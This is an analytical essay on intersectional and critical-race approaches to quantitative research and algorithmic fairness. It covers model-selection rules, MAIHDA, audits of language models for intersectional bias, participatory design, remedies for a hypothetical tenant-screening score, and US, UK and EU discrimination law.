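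Rules that keep only statistically significant terms in a model tend to drop the terms for small groups. Suppose that Black women in some courses gain 5 points less than a model predicts, and that individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 36 Black women, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the rule drops the term for this gap. With 400, the margin is about 2 points, so the rule keeps the term even though the gap is still 5 points.

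The four rules produced different models. The table shows what each model predicts for students in lecture courses who began with an average score for their class and were not retaking the course.

| Rule | Interactions kept | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 0 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Variation explained | 0 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Lowest AICc | 16 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
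| Terms chosen in advance | 16 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| Average gain in the data | | 16.7 | 20.3 | 16.4 |

The models without interactions force the gap between Black and white students to be the same for men and women, about 5.9 points. In the AICc model, the gap is 6.2 points among men but 1.5 among women. The significance rule also dropped the term for collaborative teaching because its p-value, 0.054, was above the 0.05 cutoff. Yet collaborative teaching was associated with gains 3.1 points higher, and an administrator who relied on the resulting model might have stopped paying for it.

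Van Dusen and Nissen recommend AICc, but their evidence for it is mixed. They criticize the significance rule because its prediction for white men, 19.7, is far from the actual average of 16.7. But for the 28 Black men in lecture courses, AICc's prediction was further from the actual average than the significance rule's. The small sample limits what this result shows, and differences in starting scores may explain part of the discrepancy.

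None of the 16 interactions was statistically significant. For Black women in lecture courses, the estimate was 4.6 points better than the separate effects predict, but the data are compatible with anything from about 6 points worse to 15 points better. Van Dusen and Nissen nevertheless conclude that, for every group, racism and sexism together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects, although they estimated more harm than that sum for Hispanic women.

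Van Dusen and Nissen prefer AICc partly because it is more likely than most such criteria to keep intersectional effects. That preference decided the result. By their figures, the 16 interactions improved the model's fit by about 73 points. The AICc penalty for adding them is 32 points, so they stay in the model. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, the penalty in a sample this large is nearly 10 points per term, or about 150 in all, and every interaction would have been dropped. Van Dusen and Nissen are right that a rule can hide differences between small groups, but a rule chosen because it tends to find such differences is no better a test of whether they exist.

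### Looking for interactions in hundreds of groups

Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) handles many small groups without a separate interaction term for each. The researcher first forms a group for every combination of attributes. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) combine two sexes, three racial categories, and four levels each of education, income and age to form 384 groups containing 33,000 simulated people.

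Next, the researcher estimates how much of the variation in an outcome lies between the groups:

share between groups = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the group averages and W is the variance among people within a group. If B is 9 and W is 100, about 8 percent of the variation lies between groups.

The researcher then fits a second model that adds a separate effect for each attribute, such as being a woman or being Black. If B falls from 9 to 1, these separate effects explain 89 percent of the variation between groups. The researcher interprets the remaining 11 percent as interaction.

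MAIHDA pulls the estimate for each group toward what the model expects of groups in general, because an extreme average in a small group is often due to chance. *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022), which applies the method to pupils in London, counts this as one of its advantages. The method keeps this fraction of a group's distance from the expected value:

B / (B + W / number of people in the group)

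In the first model, the expected value is the overall average. With B at 9 and W at 100, the adjustment leaves the average for a group of 100 people at 90 percent of its original distance from the overall average, and the average for a group of ten at 47 percent. In Evans and colleagues' simulated data on blood sugar, the raw group averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, but the adjusted averages ranged only from 34.2 to 48.1.

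The pull is much stronger in the second model, where B falls to 1 and the expected value is the sum of the separate effects. A group of ten keeps only 9 percent of its distance from that sum. If its members scored 11 points below it, the model would estimate a shortfall of 1 point. This protects against false alarms, but it can hide a severe interaction that affects few people.

*Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) reports simulations in which no method estimated group averages more accurately than MAIHDA under any of the conditions tested. There is more disagreement about how to interpret MAIHDA's results. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues disputed what the models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues called their concerns unfounded.

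One can see a problem of interpretation without any multilevel statistics. Take Bank 2 from the earlier comparison of three banks. Fitting separate effects of race and gender gives these results:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual approval rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Rate predicted by separate effects | 65% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| What remains | −5 | +5 | +5 | −5 |

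The bank has singled out Black women, but the remainder is the same size for every group, and it makes white men appear as disadvantaged as Black women. The remainder can therefore show that race and gender interact, but not which group the bank mistreated.

Even when a large share of the variation in an outcome lies between groups, race and gender may explain little of it. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, 23.2 percent of the variation in whether people had a regular provider lay between groups. Age explained 48.4 percent of that between-group variation, while race and gender explained about 5 percent each.

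### Nineteen groups of Asian physics students

In *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, Le, Angell and colleagues (2025) used the method to test the stereotype that Asian Americans are uniformly high achievers. They had test scores from 16,810 physics students of all races at 64 US institutions. For students who took the course from summer 2022 on, the data included 19 Asian subgroups, some based on one ethnicity and others on a combination such as white and Korean.

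Scores at the start of the course ranged from 35.1 percent in the lowest subgroup to 50.9 percent in the highest. After a semester, the lowest subgroup reached 49.5 percent, about where the highest had started. A single average for all Asian students would hide these differences. Le and colleagues didn't name the subgroups, to avoid ranking them.

At first, 4.2 percent of the variation in scores lay between racial and ethnic groups. The share fell to 1.7 percent when the researchers adjusted for which test students took, whether it was the first or second sitting, and whether they were repeating the course. Adding a separate effect for each racial or ethnic identity then removed a little over half of what was left, reducing the share to 0.7 percent. Together, the two changes removed 81.6 percent of the variation between groups, most of it before the researchers added any racial category.

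Le and colleagues have only weak evidence for describing the last 0.7 percent as genuine interaction. A variance can't be negative, so random noise alone tends to produce a small positive estimate. The model also estimated a separate remainder on each test for each of the 19 subgroups and for Asian students as a single group. None of these 40 remainders clearly differed from zero.

The study therefore strongly supports one QuantCrit principle, that researchers should question broad racial categories, but gives almost no support to the idea that identities interact. The subgroups were too small to divide further, so the study could not test race and gender together. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot show why the subgroups differ. Only 17.6 percent of students in the lowest-scoring subgroup attended a major research university, compared with up to 63.6 percent in others.

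### False alarms in language models

Researchers have also tried MAIHDA on data from language models, where it performed badly. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) invented 10,000 Indian people who varied in gender, age, sexual orientation, income, caste and religion. They had language models answer 82 questionnaire items about each person, then looked for interactions in 738 pairs of attributes, such as Muslim and woman.

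Many audits report an interaction whenever a model treats people with two attributes worse than people with only one of them. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher for anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher for depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases, so her results are 5 points from the baseline (√(3² + 4²)), farther than for either attribute alone. An audit using this rule would report an interaction even though the two effects only add together.

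Rahul and colleagues measured such false alarms by building 150 datasets that kept the effect of each attribute but contained no interactions. The usual rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. Their test compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects and corrects for the number of pairs searched. It flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset.

All the methods did worse when the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire. If a model's rating starts at 3.0, and being a woman and being Muslim each add 0.3, either attribute alone still gives a rounded 3, but the two together give 4, so rounding creates an interaction that wasn't in the original ratings. MAIHDA gave one or more false alarms in at least 73 percent of such datasets, compared with 20 percent for the new test. A method can estimate averages well and still raise false alarms when someone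 searches hundreds of combinations, so this result is consistent with the favorable simulations.

In 13 real models with publicly available weights, the new test flagged an average of 3.0 percent of the pairs, compared with 7.1 percent under the usual rule. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most in every model. When the researchers changed only the attributes of otherwise identical people, they also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The test measures assumptions about people in the models' output, not harm to those people. Still, Rahul and colleagues started from Crenshaw's claim that intersectional experience is more than the sum of its parts, and found that it usually did not hold for these models.

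### Does QuantCrit assume its conclusion?

*The Problems with QuantCrit*, in Splice Today, objects that most things, not just racism, are hard to quantify. QuantCrit's supporters could accept this, but the charge that they assume what they should prove is much harder to dismiss. In *Tenets of QuantCrit*, Van Dusen and Nissen (2021) write that researchers "take as a fact" that structural racism and sexism afflict American education, and therefore "don't have to speculate about the causes" when they discuss a gap.

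No likely result of the physics study could have led Van Dusen and Nissen to doubt their explanation. They report its racial gaps as the harm done by racism, but their data contain no measure of racism. If the gap for Black students had been twice or half as large, they would have reported more or less racism. Equal gains would not have counted against the premise either, because students who began behind would still have finished behind.

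Evans and colleagues also recommend attributing health inequities explicitly to unequal power, because they fear that readers will otherwise wrongly blame genetics. That risk is a good reason to explain that a gap in health doesn't establish a genetic cause, but it isn't evidence that unequal power caused the gap.

Defenders can reply that every model has premises, and that a study ignoring racism also makes an assumption about it. Stating a premise openly at least lets readers disagree with it. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, point out that calling something "biased" always implies a standard, which researchers often leave unstated. They draw on the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argued that objectivity requires researchers to examine their own background beliefs.

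This reply justifies the general premise better than the specific conclusions. A doctor can assume that smoking causes lung cancer, because other studies have shown it, but can't conclude that smoking caused every case on the ward. Likewise, résumé experiments and the history of segregation give researchers good reason to assume that racism affects American institutions, but not that it caused a particular 6-point gap in a physics course.

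Another reply is that researchers may choose a question because of their values and still let the evidence determine the answer. Castillo and Gillborn suggest replacing "Why are Black boys expelled more often?" with "Why do schools expel disproportionate numbers of Black boys?" The new wording directs attention to what schools do. A researcher could answer it by comparing punishments for the same behavior, and might find that teachers punished Black and white boys equally. This reply works as long as the researcher would accept and publish that finding.

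### Claims that evidence could count against

Evans and colleagues say that intersectionality is a framework for asking questions, not a testable theory, and that failing to find a statistical interaction "neither proves nor disproves" intersectional experience. They are right that Black women can face a distinctive form of discrimination that doesn't change a particular outcome. But if failing to find an interaction isn't evidence against intersectionality, then finding one can't be evidence for it.

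In 2016 the philosophers Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson showed that some typical claims about intersectionality can be read as claims about cause and effect, drawn as a causal diagram and tested. For example, someone might claim that an employer's response to a woman's name depends on whether the name also suggests that she is Black. If so, changing a man's name to a woman's should have a different effect on applications with Black names than on those with white names. That prediction can turn out false, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to separating one part of a social category from the rest still limits what such a test can show about race itself.

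To fairly test the claim that two characteristics interact, a researcher should choose an additive or multiplicative scale in advance, since the two can lead to opposite conclusions, and decide how small an interaction would be negligible. Suppose an employer's software accepts about 30 percent of applicants and the researcher treats an interaction of less than 2 percentage points as negligible. With 20,000 applications from each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points. An estimate within 0.7 points of zero would then rule out an interaction of 2 points or more, and the claim would be false for that software.

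Some existing audits come close to this standard. The large résumé test of GPT-3.5 Turbo found an interaction between race and gender, but it favored Black women. The test in which models rated job advertisements found no sign of an interaction, though it didn't specify in advance how small an effect would count as negligible. These results count against the claim that race and gender interact in every system, or always to Black women's disadvantage. They are consistent with the weaker claim that race and gender interact in some systems. The physics data on Black women are too imprecise to count for or against either claim.

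Testing the claim from critical race theory that racism in physics courses lowers Black students' gains would require measuring racism separately from the gains. Observers who didn't know the test results could record, across many courses, how often instructors call on Black and white students and how they respond to each group's mistakes. If the racial gap in gains were no larger in courses where instructors treated Black students worse, that would count against this form of the claim. Van Dusen and Nissen's study falls well short of this test. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-care program is a better model because it could have shown that Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick.

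A claim based on queer theory might be that a model learns to associate estrogen with women through repeated language. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a small model on texts that were identical except that one contained far fewer sentences linking estrogen with women. If both copies learned the association equally strongly, that would be evidence against the claim. Hafner and colleagues measured such associations only in finished models, so their results can't show what caused them. Even the two-copy experiment would test only how software learns, and testing Butler's claim about how people come to have a gender would require evidence about people.

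## How do the theories change who does the research and what counts as a remedy?

Critical race theory, intersectionality and queer theory all hold that people who live with an injustice know things about it that researchers need. Delgado's counterstories depend on this belief. Collins argued that Black women who worked in white households had a view of how those households ran that no white person shared. Ahmed's account of norms suggests that people mostly notice a norm when they do not fit it. The philosophical version of this belief is standpoint theory, which feminists such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding adapted from Marx's idea that workers can understand capitalism better than owners do. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) connects standpoint theory with Donna Haraway's concept of situated knowledge, according to which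 all knowledge is partial and depends on where it comes from.

This belief can be modest or strong. Suppose a company sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent. A tenant may know that the score counts an eviction case her landlord dropped, a problem the designers never thought about. The modest claim is that people like her notice harms that others miss. Anyone can check the court records to see if she is right. The strong claim is that tenants also have the authority to decide whether the score is unjust, so if they judge it unjust, it is.

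The modest claim has good support. For example, Costanza-Chock's experience with airport scanners revealed a problem that the scanners' own data could not have. The strong claim is harder to defend when tenants disagree. Some may want strict screening because they have lived next to someone who damaged the building. Haraway herself warned against assuming that the view from below is innocent.

A better argument for giving tenants authority is that people can have a right to a say in the rules that govern them even when they are mistaken, as voters do. That right could justify letting tenants decide whether a public housing agency scores them at all, though they could still be wrong about how often the score is inaccurate.

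### Positionality statements

In a positionality statement, researchers describe their backgrounds and how these may have shaped their work. In their review of thirty papers on intersectionality, Ovalle and colleagues state that they all live in the United States or Europe and that all but one trained mainly as computer scientists. They add that they favor equity over equality and support reparations for historical injustices.

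Supporters think positionality statements, in which researchers disclose their backgrounds, help readers look for blind spots, and that leaving them out lets one kind of researcher pass as neutral. Critics doubt that researchers can write them well. In 2023 the sociologist Jukka Savolainen and colleagues argued that someone's background also limits how well they can recognize and admit its influence. They worried that readers would start judging the author instead of the evidence. A requirement to disclose could also force gay or trans researchers to out themselves.

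In Ovalle and colleagues' review, the positionality statement's sentence about reparations is useful because it tells readers what the researchers hoped to change. A list of identities tells them much less, especially for a large team. A statement would be more helpful if it connected a researcher's background to a decision. For example, a team studying the rent score might write that none of its members had ever faced eviction, so it asked tenants to check its list of reasons for missed rent.

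### Sixteen auditors and four imaginary systems

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, tried to turn the knowledge of affected people into an audit. They held a 90-minute session at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference, with 16 queer attendees who worked in AI research or policy but had no training in auditing. Each of the four groups received a short description of an AI system or of the work behind one:

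- a therapy chatbot that learned from transcripts of real sessions and served queer youth, among others
- a free chatbot that chose advertisements based on what users told it
- a filter that removed "sexually explicit" images from social media
- a project that paid people to label hateful material so that a model could learn to reject it

The groups spent half an hour on a worksheet about what harms could occur, when in development they could arise, where someone could have prevented them, and what an auditor should ask. Participants sorted the harms into four categories that researchers had devised for risks to children online.

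| Category | What it covers | Example from the session |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, labels or promotes | A chatbot repeats clinical writing that treats queerness as an illness |
| Conduct | Behavior that a system enables | A company uses someone's coming-out story to target advertisements |
| Contact | Connections that a system makes or breaks | A filter breaks up the online spaces where queer teenagers find one another |
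| Contract | Terms that people have to accept | Queer workers can't report mistreatment in countries that would prosecute them |

All four groups traced harms to the earliest stages, when someone defines the problem and collects the data. The group that examined the image filter thought the most important question was who had defined "sexually explicit". Participants discussing the therapy chatbot also acknowledged that it might do more good than harm for someone who could not safely see a sympathetic therapist.

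The session is weak evidence that affected people find harms that other auditors miss. The worksheet already told participants that the filter disproportionately targeted queer creators and that the labeling work was low-paid and psychologically harmful. Pranav and colleagues accept that their questions may have steered the groups toward similar answers. They did not compare the session with a technical audit, and they present it as a proof of concept. A fairer test would have a community group and technical auditors examine the same real system separately, then have a third team check every harm that either group reported.

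### Queer in AI

The session took place at a workshop run by Queer in AI, a volunteer organization that began with an informal meeting at an AI conference in 2017. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) is an insiders' account of the organization, which by then had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. It had a president and officers for two years, but members dropped this structure because they thought no small group could represent such varied people, and because prominent organizers often faced harassment. Most planning now happens in online channels that any member can join. Only 4 of the 49 active channels are private, to protect personal information.

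Many of its projects began with a complaint in one of these channels. When conferences moved online during the pandemic, some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian", and registration forms demanded legal names, which could expose trans people's former names. Members worked with the organizers to fix these problems and wrote a guide for other conferences, which few have adopted. They also built a tool that checks a paper's references for authors' outdated names, and a major association for language research now uses it to check papers before publishing them.

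The organization's largest expense is helping people apply to graduate school. Over three academic years it gave 160 applicants about $128,000 for fees and tests, and asked for little paperwork. Of the 46 recipients who answered a survey, 40 percent said the money had saved them from skipping groceries or bills. But most of the money went to universities and testing companies, whose fees the organization wants abolished. Ovalle and colleagues admit this conflict but think applicants need the help now.

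They also say that volunteers reported exhaustion and anxiety, and that only people who can afford to work for free can take part. In 2022 the organization paid two administrators $33,220, a third of its spending. Paying people makes it more dependent on companies, which provided $78,000 of its $96,711 income that year. It dropped Google as a sponsor in 2021 over ethical concerns and lost $20,000 a year.

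Queer in AI also declines to speak for all queer people, which is partly why it refused when the organizers of a 2022 conference in Abu Dhabi wanted it to approve their safety measures. The refusal was sensible, since the group works only in English and has few contacts in countries where homosexuality is a crime. But refusing leaves a conference without advice, and attendees may still be in danger. A group could instead say whom it had consulted and publish any disagreements.

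### Teaching the theories to designers

Another approach is to change how designers think. In 2021, Goda Klumbytė, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor held workshops, which they described in a 2022 paper. Participants spent a day on each of four concepts from feminist and Black critical theory, and used them to design an imaginary machine learning system.

Participants began with "situating", asking which communities they felt accountable to. "Diffraction" means reading one body of thought through another, and participants used it to study how a system depends on institutions and cultural norms. "Figuration" uses characters to reveal hidden assumptions, such as Haraway's cyborg, which blurs the line between human and machine. "Critical fabulation" comes from the historian Saidiya Hartman, who used it to write about enslaved people whose voices are missing from the archives. Participants wrote stories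 about their systems from perspectives the design had ignored.

For the rent score, a designer might write a story about a woman who has an eviction record because her former partner stopped paying rent. The story could lead the designer to ask how the score treats joint leases. But because the designer made it up, the story might be wrong about how such women live, and talking to one of them would be safer.

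The three researchers also planned a four-hour version, outlined in the University of Kassel's *CritML Workshop at CHItaly 2021* (2021). Small groups would each choose one concept and use it to alter a flowchart of the usual design process. According to Klumbytė and colleagues, the 2021 workshops moved discussion from fairness toward justice. But the participants designed imaginary systems, so this doesn't show whether they later built better real ones.

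Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, argue that the 2022 paper mentions intersectionality mainly in its introduction, never names particular social categories, and doesn't explain the role of power in the workshops. They rate Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky's experiments with census data even lower because, in their view, the experiments forced people into mathematical categories. Researchers may reasonably be unsure what would meet their standard, but their criticism of the workshops is useful, because a designer can spend days reflecting on "perspectives" without learning anything about racism in housing.

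### Participation without power

Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020) argues that the communities a design affects should lead the work, with professional designers in a supporting role. This goes further than consulting people or teaching designers. The book also examines who gets to design, who benefits and who is harmed.

Companies can easily adopt the language of participation without giving anything up. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* against "participationwashing", in which involving a community becomes a way of exploiting it. A company that scores tenants might invite some of them to an afternoon of discussion, change nothing and advertise the score as "designed with tenants". Members of Queer in AI even question whether marginalized people should work at all with companies that put profit before their safety.

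One can check for participationwashing by asking what the participants could have stopped. Outsiders can see whether participation made a difference if tenants can veto a feature or the company must publish its reasons for rejecting their advice, but not if the company decides everything in private.

### Four remedies for one rent score

Disagreement about who should decide leads to disagreement about remedies. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys critics of technical fixes from fields such as philosophy, law and anthropology. Their alternatives are easier to judge when applied to the same system.

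Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants get a rent score. Of these, 800 Black and 900 white applicants would pay reliably. The score wrongly disqualifies 30 percent of the reliable Black applicants and 15 percent of the reliable white ones. It also disqualifies 70 percent of the unreliable applicants in each group. The table shows what might happen under each remedy if there are enough empty apartments. All the figures are invented.

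| | Reliable Black applicants refused | Reliable white applicants refused | Extra tenants who fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 240 of 800 (30%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | – |
| Equal error rates | 120 (15%) | 135 (15%) | 40 |
| Redesign with tenants | 140 (18%) | 85 (9%) | 25 |
| Algorithmic reparation | 40 (5%) | 135 (15%) | 80 |
| No score | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

**Equalizing error rates.** The company could lower the cutoff for Black applicants until it wrongly refused 15 percent of reliable applicants in both groups. This would house 120 more reliable tenants and 40 more who fall behind. If each tenant who falls behind costs $4,000, landlords would lose $160,000 on those 40. Landlords would object, and so would a white applicant whose score would have been high enough had he been Black. The other error rate would then differ between the groups, because the company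 would accept half of the unreliable Black applicants but only 30 percent of the unreliable white ones.

Equal error rates also would not guarantee equal treatment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" connection with what happens to people. A landlord who makes exceptions for white applicants with low scores could bring back the racial gap, and an audit of the software alone would not detect it.

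Suppose tenants help redesign the score. They point out that it penalizes people for eviction cases that landlords dropped, and the company agrees to ignore those cases. The change helps 100 reliable Black applicants and 50 reliable white ones, and narrows the gap from 15 points to about 8 without using anyone's race. Landlords would lose $100,000 on the extra tenants who fall behind on rent. They could fairly object that some landlords drop a case only because the tenant finally pays, so a dropped case may still predict late rent.

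Paying 12 tenants $30 an hour for 15 hours each would cost $5,400, so the expense doesn't justify asking them to work for free. Choosing the 12 is harder, because tenants who already have a home may care more about reliable neighbors than about people rejected because of their score. The panel should therefore include some rejected applicants.

Two sociologists and a computer scientist, Davis, Williams and Yang, proposed **algorithmic reparation** as a remedy in a 2021 paper of that name. They accuse fairness researchers of "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society rewards merit and that software only has to avoid distorting the results. One of their examples is a hiring program that Amazon began developing in 2014. The program did not use applicants' sex, but it was trained on ten years of records of a mostly male workforce, and it gave lower scores to graduates of women's colleges.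 Amazon eventually abandoned it.

Davis, Williams and Yang would give up fairness as a goal and deliberately use bias to direct resources to people society has systematically deprived of them. Reparations usually require an identifiable wrongdoer and victim, but the three drop this condition because oppression works through many institutions at once. Their reasoning is close to Freeman's complaint about the perpetrator perspective. They acknowledge that some theorists think "reparation" is the wrong word for a remedy without a specific wrongdoer. Davis and Williams (2026) develop the proposal at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

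For the rent score, reparation might mean lowering the cutoff for Black applicants until it wrongly refused only 5 percent of the reliable ones. This would deliberately give White applicants the higher error rate. Many of them would object, as would landlords, who would lose $320,000 and may have had no part in segregation. Someone would also have to decide who counts as wronged. Going by race would include a recent immigrant from Ghana. Records of where applicants' grandparents lived would be closer to the original harm but hard to obtain. Either criterion would also have to be legal.

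Davis, Williams and Yang argue that no distribution of resources is neutral, because each one reduces, worsens or preserves existing inequality. That is a good reason to repair past wrongs, but not necessarily through a landlord's cutoff. Some of the 80 extra tenants who fell behind could face eviction and end up with worse records. A city could instead use the score to find people who needed help with rent, and pay for that help from taxes. This would still favor people whom discrimination had made poor, while spreading the cost among taxpayers.

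*Algorithmic Reparation* also allows for "omitting and eradicating" systems, which here would mean not deploying the tenant-screening score. Refusal makes sense if the score is too inaccurate to use, or if people's past misfortunes should not determine where they can live. It would immediately end the harm from counting dropped eviction cases. The company would lose its product, and small landlords would object most, since one tenant who doesn't pay can cost them much of their income.

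Banning the score could also hurt some rental applicants. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after new laws stopped application forms from asking about criminal records. Before the laws, white applicants received 7 percent more calls than similar Black applicants at the companies that had to remove the question. Afterwards they received 43 percent more, probably because some employers guessed from race who had a record. Landlords without a score might also guess from race. A city that banned the score could reduce this risk by requiring landlords to publish their conditions and accept the first applicant who met them.

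## What do law and government policy allow?

If a program like the rent score is biased, a rejected applicant could sue over the bias, and an applicant who loses out under a remedy could sue over the remedy. US law on both kinds of lawsuit has shifted since 2023, and the federal government has also taken a position on the theories themselves.

### Claims that combine race and sex

American courts have mostly abandoned the trial judge's reasoning in *DeGraffenreid*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), an appeals court held that an employer could be liable for discriminating against Black women even if it treated Black men and white women well. In 1994, another appeals court applied similar reasoning to an Asian woman who had applied to direct a law program at the University of Hawaii, and in 2020 a third let women over 40 bring a claim based on sex and age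 together. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on such a claim. In 1986, one trial judge limited plaintiffs to combining two characteristics, out of concern that the number of subgroups would otherwise be endless. Since January 2025, California's civil rights laws have expressly covered any combination of protected characteristics.

A plaintiff who is allowed to bring a combined claim may still lose it. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues studied federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that plaintiffs whose claims combined characteristics were half as likely to win as other plaintiffs. Judges may have been unreceptive to these claims, but people with weak evidence may also be more likely to list every possible ground.

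A discrimination claim about software depends largely on which kind of discrimination the plaintiff alleges. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, explains the two main kinds in employment law. Disparate treatment usually means that an employer intentionally treated someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately screened out one group. A plaintiff alleging disparate impact doesn't have to prove intent, but the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

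A Black woman rejected by a hiring program will seldom have evidence that anyone meant to exclude her, so disparate impact is usually the more promising claim. To make that claim, she needs the program's results for Black women as a group, which the employer may never have calculated. If only a few Black women applied, she has the same problem with small numbers as the plaintiff in *Moore*.

The best-known American suit over hiring software has so far advanced mainly on one characteristic, age. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 the judge let him proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Age discrimination law has an easier procedure for group suits, so the ruling does not mean the judge rejected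 the race and disability claims.

The European Union's highest court has been less receptive to combined claims. David Parris, a gay lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that would pay a pension to a member's surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognize same-sex partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64. Under Irish law, no member born before 1951 who had a same-sex partner could have met the condition. In 2016 the court held that the rule did not unlawfully discriminate by sexual orientation or by age, and that combining the two could not create a new category of discrimination. The court reasoned much as the trial judge had in *DeGraffenreid*.

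A 2023 EU directive on equal pay recognizes discrimination based on sex together with another protected ground, and it gave member states until June 2026 to adopt it in national law. It could help a Black woman if her employer used software to set her wages, but not if a bank's software refused her a loan.

In Britain, section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* would let people sue over worse treatment because of a combination of two characteristics, such as race and sex, without proving discrimination on either one alone, but it has never taken effect. In 2011 the government decided not to bring it into force, citing the cost to business. Labour's election manifesto promised stronger protection, but as of May 12, 2026, the government had not published the bill it announced in July 2024, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026). The employment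 lawyer Plumbley-Jones (2026) noted in *The King’s Speech* that the bill was also missing from the next day's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for new laws. People can still bring separate race and sex claims in the same case, but they have to prove at least one of them.

Even if section 14 came into force, it would do little about most software. It covers only direct discrimination, in which someone treats a person worse because of the characteristics. A program that is not given race or sex but learns to penalize Black women through other data would more naturally fall under the section on indirect discrimination, which refers to one characteristic at a time.

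Section 14 also compares the claimant with someone who has neither characteristic, so a Black woman would have to show that she fared worse than, for example, a white man. At Bank 3 in the earlier comparison, Black women and white men did equally badly, so a Black woman would have no claim under section 14. She would do better with an ordinary sex claim that compared her with Black men, or a race claim that compared her with white women.

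### Using race to remove a racial gap

Ignoring dropped eviction cases would probably be the safest remedy for the rent score in an American court, and lowering the cutoff only for Black applicants would probably be the riskiest. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting hiring test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so they can't equalize error rates in the most obvious way, which is to set a different cutoff for each group.

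Many other methods use race without setting a separate cutoff, and legal scholars disagree about how to classify them. Some defend them as affirmative action. The leading case is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), about a training program at Kaiser Aluminum that reserved half its places for Black workers. Black workers held 1.83 percent of the plant's skilled craft jobs but made up 39 percent of the local workforce. The Supreme Court upheld the program because it was temporary, aimed to end segregation, and did not "unnecessarily trammel" white workers' interests.

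Kim, a law professor, thinks this defense concedes too much. Affirmative action needs a special justification because it treats some people differently by race. She argues that many ways of correcting an algorithm don't do that, so they need no such justification. Employers may lawfully record applicants' race, for instance, and advertise more widely to attract a more diverse pool. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man complained that his employer had advertised a post nationally instead of promoting him, and then hired a woman. The court said that having to compete against more qualified people was not a harm the law recognized.

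Her second argument is that developers have to decide what to predict, which data to use and how to handle missing records, and that equally accurate programs can disagree about many individuals. An employer might have two equally accurate programs, one that would hire 80 white applicants and 20 Black applicants, and another that would hire 70 and 30. If the employer chooses the second, at least ten white applicants miss out on jobs they would have had under the first. Kim would say they were never entitled to the use of the first program, since nothing made it the correct one.

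This argument is persuasive when a developer fixes a flaw that anyone could recognize. The correction to the health-care program, for example, began with data on race but applies the same rule to every patient. Kim counts using better data and defining the problem better among such fixes. She thinks some other strategies are probably illegal, and that the legality is unclear when a program uses race in scoring new people.

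The argument is weaker for the employer with two programs. The ten white applicants can argue that the employer used the programs' results by race to choose the one that rejected them. They could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court did allow employers to consider fairness to every race while designing a test, before anyone takes it. An employer would therefore be safer comparing the two programs on old records than switching after applicants had received their scores.

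Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, is less confident that existing law leaves enough room to reduce bias. Most methods for doing so use protected attributes or close substitutes, while American courts strongly prefer decisions that ignore them. She warns that courts could permit biased algorithms and forbid efforts to correct them. In 2019 the US housing department proposed shielding some algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they did not use race or close substitutes for it, but dropped this from the final rule. Fear of liability had already discouraged companies from measuring bias at all.

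Xiang proposes using causal methods to distinguish uses of race that cancel the effects of discrimination from uses that add to them. This would fit laws that define discrimination as acting "because of" race. But a judge would then have to accept a causal diagram, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to using for race.

### The law since 2023

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". The ruling concerned universities and did not overturn *Weber*, but it made any defense based on affirmative action look riskier. That is a practical reason to prefer Kim's approach. In 2025 the Court ruled unanimously that white, male or straight workers don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

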